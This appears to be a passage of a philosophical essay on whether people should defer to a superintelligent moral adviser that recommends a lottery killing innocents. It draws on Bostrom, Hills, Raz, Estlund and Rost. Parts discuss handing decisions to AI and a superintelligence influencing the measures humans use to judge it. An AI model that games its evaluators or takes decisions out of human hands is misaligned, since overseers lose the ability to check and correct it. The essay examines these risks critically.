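Bostrom would not defer completely even to a perfect moral judge. Suppose the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and the machine knows this. It might turn all the matter it could reach into computers that generate pleasant experiences, and kill us all because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and other animals and let the machine convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He accepts that this means acting permissibly is not his highest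 priority. Similarly, someone could believe what the adviser says about the lottery and still refuse to hold the lottery.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, goes further. The blogger expects that people would mostly ignore unwelcome moral advice from AI, and treats this as a reason to let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions themselves. Before that, there should be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and they should have made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company. Philosophers might also judge whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. These precautions are sensible, but they test arguments that people can follow and results that people can see, so an adviser could pass every test without giving anyone much reason to trust it about the lottery.

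### Being surer of the wrong than of the adviser

The philosopher G. E. Moore told sceptics that he was surer he was holding a pencil than of the premises they used to argue that he couldn't know it. People can answer the adviser in the same way. If they are surer that the lottery is wrong than that the adviser is reliable about ethics, its verdict should mainly make them trust the adviser less.

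Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that the lottery is right, and that the adviser answers 99.9% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. After hearing its verdict, your odds that the lottery is right should be:

(1 / 999,999) × (0.999 / 0.001) ≈ 1 / 1,000

The adviser has made the lottery a thousand times more credible, but you should still be almost certain that it is wrong. The adviser would need an error rate of about one in a million to bring you to even odds. By the 3/n rule, establishing that rate would require someone to check about three million of its moral answers and find no mistakes.

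You may not be entitled to so much confidence, since many slave owners were certain too. If you think that one in a thousand of people's most firmly held moral beliefs was false, you should start with a one in a thousand chance that yours is false, and the same adviser would bring you to even odds. But Bostrom's historical examples all involve cruelty that people accepted and later condemned. People have also come to accept things that horrified their ancestors, such as interracial marriage, but that harmed nobody. It is hard to find an uncontroversial case in which people were right to get over their horror at killing the innocent. An adviser that told us to stop doing something cruel would therefore deserve a more patient hearing than one that told us to kill innocent people.

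Howell discusses how to establish an adviser's record on ethics. It seems that you must already recognise the right answers, in which case you don't need the adviser. He replies that you might judge well about some values, score the adviser on those and defer to it on others. Almost everyone also agrees on some moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to torture people for fun.

This gives testers a partial answer key, but the key would include the judgment that killing innocent people by lot is wrong. The adviser has therefore made a mistake by the only key people have. Its defenders can reply that the key is wrong about this question, but that would also weaken the evidence that the adviser is reliable, since people used the same key to score its other answers. Weis's factors, by contrast, can be checked by multiplication, whatever anyone feels about the result.

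People who give the Moorean reply can't defend it by appealing to a general doubt about ethics. As Howell points out, if moral disagreement discredits experts, it also discredits our own intuitions, including the intuition that the lottery is wrong.

### What a borrowed moral belief lacks

Many philosophers think something would be missing if we took a moral conclusion on the adviser's word, even if the adviser were right and we knew it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". It seems fine to take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but odd to take her word on whether you may eat them. Hills reports that the philosopher Sarah McGrath treats this oddity as a datum. The oddity is awkward for anyone who believes in moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an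 Epistemic Peer* explains that if there are moral facts for an expert to report, trusting her about them should be no more suspicious than trusting any other expert.

Hills thinks moral understanding is missing, and she describes it as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is right can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. A minister who had only the adviser's word that the lottery was right would have to ask again about a lottery with two thousand victims, or one in which only prisoners took part, because the minister would not know why the first lottery was right.

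An official who killed people in the lottery on the adviser's word would not be acting for the right reasons either. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing and may mean well, but on her account his action lacks moral worth. Howell puts the fault in the person's character. Someone who knows only from others that an act is right may feel no inclination to do it, and the belief may not fit with anything else she thinks.

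These are real losses, but they are a weak reason to refuse to defer. Hills allows that some people should trust moral testimony. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposed sexism but was bad at recognising it, and who should have believed the women who pointed it out. Compared with a far better moral judge, we might all be like Peter. If refusing meant committing a grave wrong, it would be self-indulgent to refuse for the sake of our own moral worth, and Howell accepts that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of judging for oneself. But the women could explain their reasons to Peter, and he sometimes then saw the point, whereas the adviser has no explanation that we could ever learn from.

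### Whether the adviser's word could make the policy right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about the lottery. If it were right because the adviser recommended it, then sparing everyone would have been right had the adviser recommended that, and there would have been no independent fact about what is right for the adviser to judge better than we do. Anyone who defers to the adviser because it is good at finding out what is right must therefore accept that it recommends the lottery because the lottery is right. The reasons for the lottery must then hold whether or not the adviser mentions them, and its recommendation can only be evidence that they exist.

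Some commands change what people ought to do. If a government requires people to drive on the left, they ought to drive on the left, even though neither side was better before the rule. But the rule has this effect because drivers already had a reason not to crash into each other.

### Being right and having the right to rule

A government that acted on the adviser's word would be claiming practical authority over its citizens, a right to direct what they do. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". In his theory, the service conception, an authority has to help people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

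- People would act more in line with their own reasons if they followed the authority than if they didn't.
- It is better to get the matter right than to decide it for oneself.
- The authority bases its commands on reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

If the adviser were right about the lottery, it could meet the first and third conditions, and perhaps the second. In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. Nobody could form reliable beliefs about the adviser's ethics, so under this requirement it would have no authority over the lottery even if it were right. But Kirby finds other passages in which Raz seems to drop the requirement. Without it, the adviser could have authority over people who had every reason to doubt it. *The Limits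 of Razian Authority* discusses a similar complaint by Scott Hershovitz, that the first condition does not rule out the legitimacy of a rational and expert dictator.

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. A surgeon may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy, and he asks anyone who claims power because of their knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he points out that if knowing best gave people the right to rule, we could find out whether Catholics had that right just by deciding whether they were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

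*Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the usual argument for rule by experts: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only an elite knows them. Estlund grants both points for the sake of argument and denies that those who know should rule. His objection is stronger against rule by a superintelligence, because it would be hard to maintain that voters knew as much as it did.

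The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose reply to Estlund appears in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that incompetent people should not have power over others. He doesn't claim that expertise is enough to justify power. Every voter might count as incompetent compared with a superintelligence, but this would not show that the superintelligence has the right to rule.

Estlund thinks a political justification must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including many mistaken ones, but need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious. He draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires a government to justify its use of power with reasons that citizens can assess. Someone chosen by the lottery would want to know why she had to die. The government could tell her only that the adviser had been right about other things, because nobody in the government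 would know the reason.

### Rulers far more capable than the people they rule

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories like these assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He imagines a superintelligence that tries to do its job, has power only over a limited area, and answers to humans who can legally suspend it. He tests this arrangement against six requirements and finds that it fails four of them for reasons that go beyond today's technical limits. Better institutions might deal with two of the failures, the tendency of the machine's powers to spread and the danger of depending on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, which concern public reason and domination, need new political theory. In Philip Pettit's theory, domination exists whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if they never use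 it.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't inspect from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they could inspect all of it. The program COMPAS, which estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, is an example of the first kind, because people couldn't inspect its workings only because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Rost thinks public reason fails permanently only when humans could not follow the reasoning at all, and he expects this of a superintelligence. He concedes that if people lack only access to the reasoning, the problem is technical. Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that has an explanation would therefore undercut much of this part of the argument.

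Raz's theory looks more promising for a superintelligence, because people could judge its record without following its reasoning. But they would need to compare what happened under its rule with what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence might change the world too much for anyone to make this comparison, and it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Rost says that Raz restricts his theory to people who can still evaluate the authority's performance. Kirby's evidence suggests that Raz was less consistent than that. Whatever Raz intended, people who can't evaluate an authority can't tell a legitimate one from an impostor. The lottery is even harder to judge, because even if statisticians knew exactly how it had affected life expectancy and incomes after ten years, they could not tell from these figures whether the killings had been right.

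One objection to Rost is that a machine that governs people is bound to fail a test built from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, so it doesn't reject everything. This is a partial answer, since someone who cares only about outcomes could reject public reason as a requirement. Rost regards this view as the best case for government by AI, but points out that its supporters would still need an independent way to judge the outcomes.

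### Rules that people obey without knowing the grounds

Most people could not explain why their central bank raised interest rates or why a court read a statute as it did, but they comply with these decisions anyway. If this is reasonable, it may seem unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

Trusting courts and central banks is reasonable because other people can check their work. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can finish it and object. Central banks publish minutes, and their officials testify to legislators. Those legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. These checks work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer questions, and its leaders may still lose their jobs. Rost argues that with a superintelligence all the checks would weaken together, because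 each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance.

Estlund adds that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. Juries have this authority partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth, and partly because people with very different views can accept the procedure. Estlund thinks democratic laws, such as an unjust tax, can bind us in the same way. But he assumes the tax leaves its victim enough for a decent life, and says there must be limits. A law that killed a thousand innocent people a year would surely exceed them, even if a legislature had passed it after a fair debate.

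A government can still listen to the adviser. It could ask what the adviser predicts would happen without the lottery, test those predictions, and ask rival machines to look for a policy that achieves as much without killing anyone. Similarly, the Wisconsin court let judges consider the COMPAS score but did not let it decide the sentence. Rost doubts that this division between advising and deciding can last once the machine is far more capable than the judges, because it depends on the judges being able to think for themselves. They can still do so when the question is whether to kill a thousand healthy people.
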